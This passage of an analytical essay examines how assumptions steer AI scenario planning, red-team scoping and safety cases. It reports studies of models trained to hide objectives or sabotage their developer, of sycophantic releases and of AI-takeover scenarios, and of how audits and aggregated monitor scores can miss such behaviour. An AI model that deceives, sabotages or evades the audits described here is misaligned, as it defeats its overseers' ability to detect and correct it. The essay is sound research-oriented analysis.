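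Read literally, the rule about the leading developer also excludes a future in which China is far ahead and no treaty exists. The rule removes any future in which the leading developer is a year ahead of everyone and the American lead over China is less than a year. That combination is contradictory if the leader is an American company, but it is possible if the leader is Chinese, because there is then no American lead.

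Yes-or-no questions lose information too. The team counted guardrails as sufficient unless misuse caused more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or a change of more than 3 per cent in election outcomes. Guardrails that failed to prevent a cyberattack causing $90 billion in damage could still count as sufficient.

The main drawback of morphological analysis is that each extra parameter doubles the number of combinations. All 25 original parameters would have given more than 33 million. The Centre's team made the task manageable by checking parameters in pairs and groups of three, but the project still took from August 2024 to April 2025. The advantage is that the method leaves a record, so anyone who disagrees with a rule can restore the futures it removed. A group that goes straight to two axes may never write down what it passed over.

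The team at first assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. Some of the 20 outside experts who reviewed the drafts thought rival states might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so the Arms Race scenario now has an ending for each possibility.

### Starting from national security

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a one-day workshop. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the scenarios and the discussion.

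The organisers used three variables: AI capability in 2030, with five levels from a stall to superintelligence; whether people could control AI reliably; and whether there were many leading developers, two or one. From the 30 combinations, they chose five for their relevance to national security, preferring extreme and neglected cases.

| Scenario in 2030 | Main concern | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
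| AI Stall: little progress since the mid-2020s | Misuse | Promote adoption; strengthen cyberdefences |
| Precarious Precipice: very capable AI, just short of AGI | Economic upheaval; people gradually lose influence | Manage disruption; coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition: several controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower: one controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
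| Rogue ASI: uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent its development |

Because controllability is one of the workshop's variables, loss of control gets its own scenario whether or not a storyteller thinks to include it. Three of the five scenarios, which participants received beforehand in a background paper, included superintelligence by 2030. The workshop's overarching finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The discussion could show what governments might need to do in such a future, but it could hardly show that this future warranted three of the five scenarios.

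Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue for preparing on grounds that do not depend on the workshop. They write that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence in five years would be too serious to ignore, given the possible consequences. Although they think controllable superintelligence is very unlikely on short timelines, they include it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

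Participants sometimes looked beyond the chosen variables. Those who discussed AI Stall talked mainly about the spread of AI through the economy, which was not one of the three variables. With capability fixed, they looked for something else that could change, and concluded that adoption alone would transform national security. Holding one variable constant can therefore help people notice another they had overlooked.

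The workshop considered two versions of Hyperpower, one in which an American actor controls the only superintelligence and another in which China does. When discussing the American version, participants feared nuclear war, military coups and permanent domination, but they also debated whether superintelligence might solve most of the world's problems. When discussing the Chinese version, some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody identified any benefits.

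This resembles an experiment in which only the name of the country changes, but the name gave participants reason to expect different behaviour. The United States is Canada's ally, and participants distinguished between the two political systems. It is harder to explain why the possible medical or scientific benefits disappeared from the discussion, since a Chinese superintelligence could presumably discover the same medicines. The reaction may have come from the label, or from a few forceful speakers in a small group.

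Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate "no regrets" policies, which help in most scenarios, from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The first group includes better detection of new diseases, protection for whistleblowers and emergency plans shared between countries. They argue that governments may need to pursue both groups as soon as possible, but some of the bets conflict. The bet for AI Stall is to speed up adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while Precarious Precipice may require international limits on how far societies automate. A government could draft both plans, but it would have to decide which scenario it was in before carrying either out.

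RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) instead sets out eight futures in a grid, based on published work and 26 interviews. The two rows are centralised and decentralised development of AGI. In the four columns, AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because its development stops. The futures have names such as Cold War 2, The Wild Frontier and The AGI Coup.

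The columns are outcomes, defined by their effect on American power, rather than uncertainties about causes. This builds a political-conflict frame into every cell. A scenario can include mass unemployment or a pandemic, but these matter mainly for how they affect the balance between states. A future in which the United States and its rivals both gain has no column of its own. Pavel and colleagues mention the possibility but include it in the first two columns, reasoning that one side usually gains more.

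Their summary presents the degree of centralisation as crucial in determining the geopolitical outcome. The grid can't support this, because it pairs each level of centralisation with all four outcomes. Any support must come from the reasoning in the stories or from the interviews, in which experts regularly named centralisation as important. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that blind spots among their interviewees, most of them AI experts, could have carried over into the scenarios. Unlike the Canadian report, theirs makes no specific policy recommendations. It sets out the assumptions behind each future and leaves policymakers to judge how plausible they are.

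All three projects use the number or dominance of AI developers as a main variable. That may be because it matters, but the projects also share people. The experts consulted by the Centre for Future Generations included Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for his support. They also included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. The shared choice of variable is therefore weaker evidence of its importance than it would be if the three teams had no contact with each other.

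### Writing one period at a time

Kokotajlo and Lifland had meanwhile been working on a scenario without a grid, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to describe the future they considered most likely in as much detail as they could. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. They then discarded the whole draft and repeated the process.

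Order matters here, unlike on a grid, because the writers settle each period before writing the next. Writers who choose the most plausible next step every time can still miss the most plausible story. Suppose the first period can go two ways, A with a probability of 60 per cent and B with 40 per cent. A has four equally likely continuations, so each complete story that starts with A has a probability of 0.6 × 0.25 = 15 per cent. B has one continuation with a probability of 90 per cent, so that story has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 per cent. Writers working step by step would choose A and finish with a story less than half as likely as the one through B.

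Starting again gives some protection, because the writers know where A leads and can try B. But they remember the first draft, so the second is not independent of it. Feedback from more than 100 people may have helped more, at least where the reviewers began from different assumptions.

The published scenario has two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the "race" ending first, then added a more hopeful "slowdown" ending, which starts from roughly the same premises and went through several versions. Comparing the two helps readers think about the decisions made after the story divides. It can't show the importance of anything before that point, such as the assumption that a single American company, the fictional OpenBrain, leads its competitors by three to nine months.

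The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes this assumption by putting two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. The author kept the original's timeline because changing too many things at once would make the results hard to interpret. The second major change is that OpenBrain's best AI fights back. In the original's slowdown ending, OpenBrain discovers that this AI has dangerous goals of its own and shuts it down without much resistance.

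The middle of the story changes almost completely. Companies rush their products to market, and a faulty software update by an AI kills four hospital patients, which alarms the public and the government. OpenBrain's AI lets Chinese hackers steal it, then spreads copies of itself around the world and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. After an Iranian drone attack on a data centre, the AIs negotiate. Two dangerous AIs get three-quarters of outer space between them, and the rest goes to an AI that serves the United States and its allies.

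It is hard to tell how much of this comes from having more companies. The author thinks competition makes at least one trustworthy AI more likely, but also admits being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Besides the two major changes, alignment is slightly easier in this story, the American government is more competent, and AIs are more persuasive. Testing every combination of the five changes would take 2⁵ = 32 stories, the same problem the Centre for Future Generations faced with its 512. Testing only the two major changes would still take four stories, pairing either one or three leading companies with an AI that resists or one that does not.

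Despite these differences, the ending closely resembles the original slowdown. In both, a new AI enforces an agreement that the other AIs have designed. This surprised the author, who had tried two other endings and run into problems with each. The similarity might reflect how powerful AIs would bargain, or, as the author concedes, a lack of imagination, since the idea of the enforcing AI came from the original. The author also thought the agreement could easily have collapsed into world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. A scenario can therefore leave out a future simply because it is hard to write.

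Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval and treaty a little too fast and optimistic, but took it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises, which share many of the scenario's assumptions.

### Do scenarios change how people judge?

Supporters of scenario planning usually defend it for its effects on participants, whether or not the predictions come true. Psychologists and management researchers have tested some of these effects in business and investment decisions.

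In an experiment reported in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Meissner and Wulf found that scenario planning improved the quality of decisions and reduced the framing effect, the tendency to be swayed by how a decision is presented. This is encouraging, because the effect resembles the one Tversky and Kahneman found in their disease problem. But it concerns the wording of a choice that participants can see. The fault-tree experiments give reason to doubt that people who work through four scenarios will also notice a fifth that the axes left out.

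*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) reports field experiments on how scenarios affect experts' judgment. The experts' confidence did not generally fall, contrary to the common claim that scenarios cure overconfidence. Their opinion of an investment improved if the investment would be useful in the scenario they considered and worsened if it would not. Experts who had worked with several scenarios also tended to prefer more flexible investments.

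The preference for flexibility is what scenario planners hope for. The other result makes the choice of scenarios more important. If each scenario shifts judgement towards the measures that suit it, a set with several similar scenarios will shift judgement repeatedly in the same direction. In the Canadian workshop, a plan for dealing with superintelligence would be useful in three of the five scenarios. An official who treated the five as equally likely would give the plan a 60 per cent chance of being needed, twelve times the 5 per cent that Cass-Beggs and da Mota used in arguing that governments should prepare. Neither they nor the Centre for Future Generations assigned probabilities to their scenarios.

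## Red-team scoping: how the list of harms directs the search

A red team tests a working system, which may do something nobody expected, whereas a scenario workshop can discuss only the futures its members have imagined. But the testers will notice unexpected behavior only if they create a situation in which it happens, and the scope largely determines which situations they create.

*AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, treats the threat model as central to an exercise. A threat model describes who might use or attack a system and what harm could follow, so it determines which tests are fair and how testers should judge the results.

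The organisers would face about eight scoping decisions for the AI agent in the invented blackout. For each decision, the table lists a choice that would introduce one of the three frames.

| Decision | Technical failure | Misuse | Political conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| System boundary | The agent and its sensors | Contractors' accounts | The company's launch schedule |
| Assumed adversary | None, only a tired operator | A criminal or an insider | A hostile state |
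| List of harms | Wrong action without malice | Deliberate power cuts | Retaliation against the wrong country |
| Testers | Control engineers | Security specialists | Diplomats |
| Access | Training records | Login records | Correspondence about competitors |
| Example prompts | A frozen sensor | A suspicious instruction | An outage during a trade dispute |
| Time | Hours of routine operation | Hours of attempted intrusion | Hours of simulated crisis |
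| Reporting categories | Malfunction | Security breach | Escalation |

Few teams have the budget to cover the whole table. A company that orders a test of its software will probably think first of engineers and security specialists, so the last column may stay empty even though nobody decided to leave it out.

### The system and the people who use it

Microsoft's AI red team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with a possible harm and working back to ways of causing it, instead of starting with a known method of attack. They think this makes the findings more relevant to the real world. It also means that most other decisions depend on which harms the team lists.

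The Microsoft team distinguishes an AI model from the system around it. In one video-processing application, the flaw was in an outdated piece of ordinary software, so testing only the AI model would have missed it. The same model can also pose different risks in different products. A mistake matters more when the model summarises patient records than when it helps somebody write a story.

All of Microsoft's examples concern products. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) argues that red-teamers should also consider the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it. If the grid agent's red team examined only the software, its scope would include the frozen sensor and perhaps the contractor's account, but not the competitor whose progress made the company hurry.

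Some systems may never be red-teamed. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* observes that specialised scientific models are often left out of the discussion, possibly because AI safety debates focus on powerful general-purpose models. An agent built only to run power networks could be overlooked for the same reason.

Organisers also choose whom the testers pretend to be. Microsoft's team plays ordinary users, including people in distress, as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that most AI safety research assumes an attacker, but they think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose.

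OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health, but it had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the other tests looked good and a small group of users liked it. It began withdrawing the update within days.

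OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in the model for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems. But sycophancy was not on the list of harms that could stop a launch, so OpenAI weighed a few testers' unease against favourable numbers. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding a test for sycophancy.

### What testers look for

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried a more deliberate way of steering testers. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a language model. A program generated each person's instructions by combining up to five elements: the rule the model should break, how hard to push, the type of use, a topic of the tester's choice and sometimes a demographic group to target. The study focused particularly on hate speech and stereotypes.

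The researchers compared a sample of these conversations with two earlier exercises that had given more open instructions, one by the AI company Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacking conference. They added conversations in which real users had flagged a bad response, then had a computer sort everything into 20 groups by content. Five of the groups show the pattern:

| Content of the conversation | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
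|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Account passwords and security; stories | 9 | 476 | 10 | 83 |
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| Image analysis and software | 1 | 11 | 0 | 426 |
| All 20 groups | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

Testers given open instructions searched unevenly. Anthropic's testers often asked for help with malicious acts, and many of those at DEF CON tried to obtain passwords and private data, while STAR's testers searched where their instructions directed them. The last column is more worrying, because the groups for advice and for images and software contain 44 per cent of the conversations that users flagged but less than 1 per cent of the red-team conversations.

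That comparison exaggerates the gap. A user may flag an answer because it is useless rather than dangerous, STAR's testers could not upload documents, and the exercises differed in many ways besides their instructions. Even so, three red teams with different instructions all spent little time on some of the most common complaints.

The level of detail in a list also affects what testers find. The model was equally likely to produce hateful or stereotyped content about each race and about each gender, but it was more likely to do so about certain combinations of race and gender, including some groups of non-white women. Testers whose instructions named only a race or only a gender would probably have missed this.

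### Testers and their access

STAR also examined who should judge the results. When a conversation targeted a demographic group, members of that group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for outsiders. The difference was clear for hate speech (50 against 41 per cent), but for stereotypes (44 against 41 per cent) it could easily be due to chance. Testers were not significantly better at provoking such content about their own group.

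In this study, the choice of people affected what counted as harm more than it affected the results of the search. For the grid agent, engineers could perhaps run most of the tests, but someone with diplomatic experience should judge whether a neighbouring government would mistake the agent's behaviour for an attack.

Even well-chosen testers can fail if they lack the right access. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and avoid revealing it. Four teams who did not know the objective then searched for it. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

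With only four teams, skill or luck could explain part of the difference, but an organiser who had hired only the fourth team would not have learned of the hidden objective. The type of access a team has also suits some frames better than others. Training data can help explain technical failures by showing why a model misbehaves, but it will not show who holds the contractor's password or why the company launched early.

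### Starting from examples

Marks and colleagues could not repeat their audit with the same people, who now knew the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes getting around this by having AI agents do the searching. Researchers can start every agent from exactly the same point, as often as they like.

A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. One common problem was that agents fixated on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts with a 13 per cent chance each would succeed at least once in

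1 − 0.87⁴ = 43 per cent

of cases, so fresh starts can produce an improvement of this size without any individual searcher getting better. Human teams may benefit in the same way if they work separately before they compare notes, although Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes struggle in ways that people would not.

Organisers can also supply the early hypothesis by giving testers examples. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher supplies it as written seed instructions, each describing a situation or behaviour to test. An AI auditor turns each seed into a conversation with the target model, inventing users and tools as needed, and another AI model scores the transcript.

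Anthropic first ran 111 seeds on 14 models. The behaviours it listed included deception, sycophancy, resisting shutdown, seeking power and helping with harmful requests. Most of these are technical failures, the last is misuse, and none concerns conflict between states.

Details within a seed can also change the finding. In one set of tests, Anthropic had the target model work for a fictional company, where it came across evidence of wrongdoing, and measured whether it would report this to outsiders without being asked. GPT-5's average score was about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Anthropic removed the instruction that let the model act on its own, the score fell below 0.05. If a team had written only one of these seeds, its impression of the model would have depended heavily on which one it wrote.

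In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* raised the number of seeds to 181. It also warned that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly trigger each behaviour, a number that is "largely arbitrary". So the scores are useful for comparing models on the same seeds, but they can't show how often a model deceives people in ordinary use.

Many organisations now start from this list. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri, and Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will regard the results as neutral. The current version, *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seeds, and users can run all or some of them. Independence from Anthropic should make the results more credible, but organisations that run the same seeds and find nothing may all have missed the same problem.

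### When extra information makes a search worse

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment on such starting points. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and asked an AI investigator to identify the behaviour. In the basic condition, the investigator could only chat with the model. In another, it could also read summaries of 50 Petri conversations with that model, selected from 106 seeds as the most concerning or bizarre. The researchers ran each condition 16 times per model, for 896 investigations per condition.

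The summaries contained real information about the model, so one would expect them to help. Instead, the success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. The total also hides two large changes in opposite directions:

| Hidden behaviour | Found by chat alone | Found with Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |

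Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those who did not. In half of these investigations, they asked questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Investigators without the summaries almost never asked about self-preservation. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's standard seeds concentrate on a fairly narrow set of scenarios, many of them opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. An investigator who began with these scenarios was less likely to come across a model's concern for animals.

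This is good evidence that a list of examples can keep a search from finding things it would otherwise have found. But it covers only one AI investigator, and people might be more willing to put the summaries aside. It also compares having the summaries with not having them, so it doesn't test whether it matters when investigators see them. An order test would give half of the investigators the summaries at the start and the other half only after they had questioned the model for a while.

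### How to spend a hundred hours

A scope can include every frame and still neglect one through the timetable. Suppose that the grid agent has three flaws, one for each frame, and that a tester working in the right area finds each at a rate of 0.05 per hour. The chance of finding a flaw within *h* hours is then

1 − exp(−0.05*h*).

The organisers have 100 hours to divide.

| Hours for technical failure, misuse and political conflict | Technical flaw found | Misuse flaw found | Political flaw found | All three found |
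|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 15 and 5 | 98% | 53% | 22% | 11% |
| 33⅓ each | 81% | 81% | 81% | 53% |

Although the three flaws are equally easy to find, a reader of the first team's report would probably conclude that the agent has a technical problem, may have a security problem and has no political problem.

An uneven split can be right if some flaws matter more than others. If finding a flaw is worth *w*, the next hour spent looking for it is worth about *w* × 0.05 × exp(−0.05*h*), and the best split makes this value equal for all three areas. Spending 80 hours on the technical flaw and 5 on the political one would be best only if finding the technical flaw were worth exp(0.05 × 75), or about 43, times as much as finding the political one. An organiser may have good reasons to favour technical failure, but would probably not defend a ratio that large.

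Suppose the organisers use the first round's results to divide the next 100 hours, in proportion to the number of flaws found in each area. After the 80/15/5 split, there is a 36 per cent chance that the first round found only the technical flaw, in which case technical failure gets all 100 hours. There is a 40 per cent chance that it found the technical and misuse flaws, in which case each of those areas gets 50. In both cases political conflict gets no time, so it produces no findings in the second round and gets no time in the third. If the organisers had kept giving it five hours a round, the chance of finding its flaw would have reached 92 per cent after ten rounds.

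Misuse can rise from 15 hours to 50 under the rule, so the rule does not always favour the largest area. The danger is that it cuts a small share of the hours to zero, and the organisers can then cite the lack of findings as a reason.

A short search that finds nothing should count for much less than a long one. If the organisers begin with even odds that an area contains a flaw, 80 hours without a finding reduce the probability to about 2 per cent, while five hours reduce it only to 44 per cent. Conversely, Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns that a larger number of harmful outputs may only show that a company has expanded its testing.

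Real flaws vary in how easy they are to find, and a good tester may notice a security problem while looking for a technical one. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws a particular team will miss, but it shows why a report should list the hours spent on each area next to the findings.

### What the report has room for

Testers can also find the evidence but lose it while writing the report. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this stage of Anthropic's own process in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They prepared five versions of a Claude model, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work. A researcher who did not know which versions were the saboteurs audited them using about 2,100 transcripts, which Petri produced from about 700 seeds.

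The automated summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours, mainly by reading the transcripts with the most alarming scores. Almost all the summaries of individual transcripts had described the sabotage correctly, but the evidence disappeared when the system combined thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other, milder misbehaviour.

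The report had a category for unprompted sabotage of Anthropic, but having the right category was not enough in this case. Many of the incriminating transcripts were in a vaguer one, "unprompted bizarre behavior". An open category can evidently be useful if somebody reads the transcripts in it.

The test was fairly easy in some respects, because the auditor knew the task was to identify saboteurs and the researchers had not trained the models to hide what they were doing. It was also harder than usual in one respect, because even the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones. If the saboteurs had been compared with a released model, the automated scores would have been enough to identify all three.

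People can also put an unfamiliar observation into a familiar category. One of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* was becoming drastically more peppy as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but Sheshadri and colleagues report that investigators mistook it for sycophancy. In the blackout, someone writing a report with headings only for malfunctions and security breaches might record a dangerous misunderstanding with the neighbouring state as "slow incident response". Participants in the fault-tree experiments similarly underused the category "all other problems".

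### Narrow scope and open search

A red team need not look for everything. Scale AI, a company that provides data and testing to AI developers, has promoted the view that red teams should test against clear product safety specifications and realistic threat models instead of abstract ethical principles.

A narrow scope makes results comparable. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report on tests with 1,849 prompts about one kind of harm. The leading open-weight model produced a violation in 44 per cent of cases, every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, and the two best stayed under 1 per cent. They also advise teams to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts. A developer can repeat such a test after a fix, and the team knows it has finished when it has run every prompt.

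Another advantage of a narrow search is depth. If testers find a certain flaw at a rate of only 0.01 per hour, they have a 28 per cent chance of finding it in a third of the 100 hours and a 63 per cent chance in all 100. Splitting the time equally among three such flaws still finds more of them on average. But a government that has to know about one particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, would reasonably prefer the deeper search.

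However, a fixed set of tests measures only harms that somebody has already defined. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider this the main difference between a benchmark and red-teaming, which can discover new kinds of harm. Readers may also forget how narrow the scope was. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", and they proposed a bank of questions to guide the design of these exercises.

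Open search takes more work and is harder to summarise. One of Anthropic's agents, which searches broadly for any concerning behaviour, found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Rates from such a search are also hard to interpret. Anthropic cautions that its researchers deliberately looked for interesting failures and often tailored scenarios to particular models, so a lower rate for one model may only mean that they had not found the right scenario for it.

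An open search still has to start somewhere. *AlphaPetri*, a proposal on the LessWrong forum, argues that handwritten seeds reflect their writers' assumptions and suggests generating seeds automatically. In a small pilot, the automatic seeds did about as well as handwritten ones. Using them would save work, but the pilot does not yet show that they find what people overlook.

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes the beginnings of recent real conversations and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Auditors look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common each will be, then check the estimates after release. This should help with everyday problems such as sycophancy, and with the requests for advice that the three red teams in the *STAR* comparison largely ignored. It is less suited to rare disasters, since a network company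 could replay a year of its agent's ordinary work without encountering a trade dispute.

Anthropic has connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines chosen behaviours in much more depth, so a team can search broadly first and then concentrate on whatever seems most serious. The result still depends on the first search, which is more likely to miss the political conflict frame than any other, because commercial pressure seldom appears in a conversation with a model. To include that frame, a red team would have to test the company as well, for instance by giving managers a worrying but uncertain finding just before a launch and seeing whether they postpone it. In April 2025, OpenAI's managers faced roughly that choice and went ahead with the launch.

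## Safety cases: how the top-level claim selects the evidence

A red team's findings often become evidence in an argument that a system is ready for use. A safety case is that argument written out in full so a reviewer can check how each finding supports the conclusion, though its writers choose which conclusion to argue for.

Suppose the company behind the blackout wants to put its agent back on the network. The top-level claim in its safety case is that the agent will not disconnect more than 10,000 homes without human approval. Its engineers split this into three sub-claims: the agent asks for approval before any disconnection of that size, nobody can bypass the request, and the operators understand what they are approving. They support the first with test logs, the second with the results of an attempted break-in, and the third with a study of operators at work.

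A reviewer then looks for defeaters. The test logs may come from an older version of the agent, or an operator at the end of a night shift may approve anything. A more serious defeater concerns the step from the sub-claims to the top-level claim. The agent could cut power to 360,000 homes by disconnecting 9,000 at a time, forty times in a row, without asking anyone, and all three sub-claims would still be true.

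Fixing this would improve the case, but the neighbouring state would still have no place in it.

### Three claims about one agent

The company could have argued for something quite different. The table gives three other top-level claims for the same agent.

| Top-level claim | Evidence the company needs | Questions it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is unable to plan an attack that would black out a region | Results on increasingly hard attack tasks, with experts helping the agent to do its best | Could it cause a blackout by mistake? How long will the claim stay true? |
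| Safeguards prevent anyone from using the agent to cut power illegally | Attempts to trick the agent; records of passwords, filters and response times | Would it cut power without being asked? Are the safeguards switched on everywhere? |
| The agent will not pursue aims that harm the network or its customers | Its behaviour in tests; training records; studies of its internal workings | What if it means well and is wrong? What if an authorised operator gives a harmful order? |

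Even together, the three claims do not rule out accidents. An agent that cannot plan an attack, that nobody can misuse and that has no harmful aims might still open forty circuit breakers because a sensor has frozen.

People writing a safety case can overlook whether the safeguards are switched on everywhere, even though the question may look obvious. Testers can attack a filter for weeks and learn a great deal about its strength without finding out where it is off. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its safeguards against misuse made jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions, much harder to produce. It also considered other routes, such as theft of the model and exemptions for trusted users, and judged them unlikely. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that should have blocked help with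 biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

### An aircraft that had flown for thirty years

The people who write a safety case may also believe the top-level claim before they begin. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, the Nimrod XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan after escaped fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the official review concluded that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 had all played a crucial part, and that earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

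The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the review quoted in the London Review of Books.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case largely as a way to document what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". An open hazard looks like unfinished paperwork to someone who already believes the aircraft is safe, whereas someone who suspects it is dangerous would see a possible accident.

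The safety case missed the catastrophic fire risks from the hot-air duct and the in-flight refuelling modification. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints Haddon-Cave's conclusion that proper skill and care would have identified these risks and avoided the loss of the aircraft.

The thirty-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The last of the three design flaws dated from 1989, and work on the safety case began in 2001, so the Nimrod had flown with all three for only about twelve years. The earlier years provided little evidence of how the flaws would behave together.

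This failure looks more like anchoring on the belief that the aircraft was safe than like a red team missing a harm that its instructions never mention, because fire was well within the scope of the safety case.

But Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence and cynicism. In a speech to the nuclear industry, he listed "prior assumptions of safety" among many shortcomings, including routine outsourcing, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only the process (Haddon-Cave, 2017). A careless team might have missed the duct even if asked to prove that the Nimrod was dangerous.

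Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but recommended calling them "Risk Cases", which would at least remind authors to start from what could go wrong. The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

### Does arguing for safety bias the search?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016, first circulated in 2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead, by listing the ways it could cause harm and working out how each might happen.

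Leveson's concern extends to regulators. Another engineer, summarising the argument on a mailing list for safety specialists, wrote that regulators who read a well-organised case may adopt its authors' way of thinking when they should be acting as adversaries.

In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2014) replied by pointing to civil aviation, where the US regulator lets some of the manufacturers' own engineers approve designs on its behalf. He asked why those engineers don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. A post in the related thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* added that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that the writer saw no systematic bias in either.

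The comparison is useful, but later events made it less reassuring. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, American investigators criticised the regulator for relying too heavily on Boeing's own employees. This supports the view that safety cases are not uniquely vulnerable to bias, but it also suggests that bias can persist in an industry for years without experienced people noticing it.

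Some supporters of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject objections that rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write a safety case at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They also observe that one could ask the same questions of any safety activity. For example, the people who write a hazard analysis may also be influenced by their employers.

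Neither side has much direct evidence. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the main criticisms, but a study of practitioners' opinions can't show whether they are biased. Comparing accident rates would not resolve this either, because countries and industries that use safety cases differ from those that don't in many other ways.

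An experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give many teams of engineers the same aircraft file, with several dangers planted in it. Half the teams would write a case that the aircraft is safe, and the other half would list ways it could crash. The researchers would then count how many planted dangers each team found.

The second group might not do better at everything. In the *AuditBench* experiments, reading about a model's most alarming behaviour made an AI investigator worse at finding some hidden behaviours. Someone who looks hard for one kind of danger can miss another, so the frame of a risk case might also be too narrow.

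### When a model outgrows its tests

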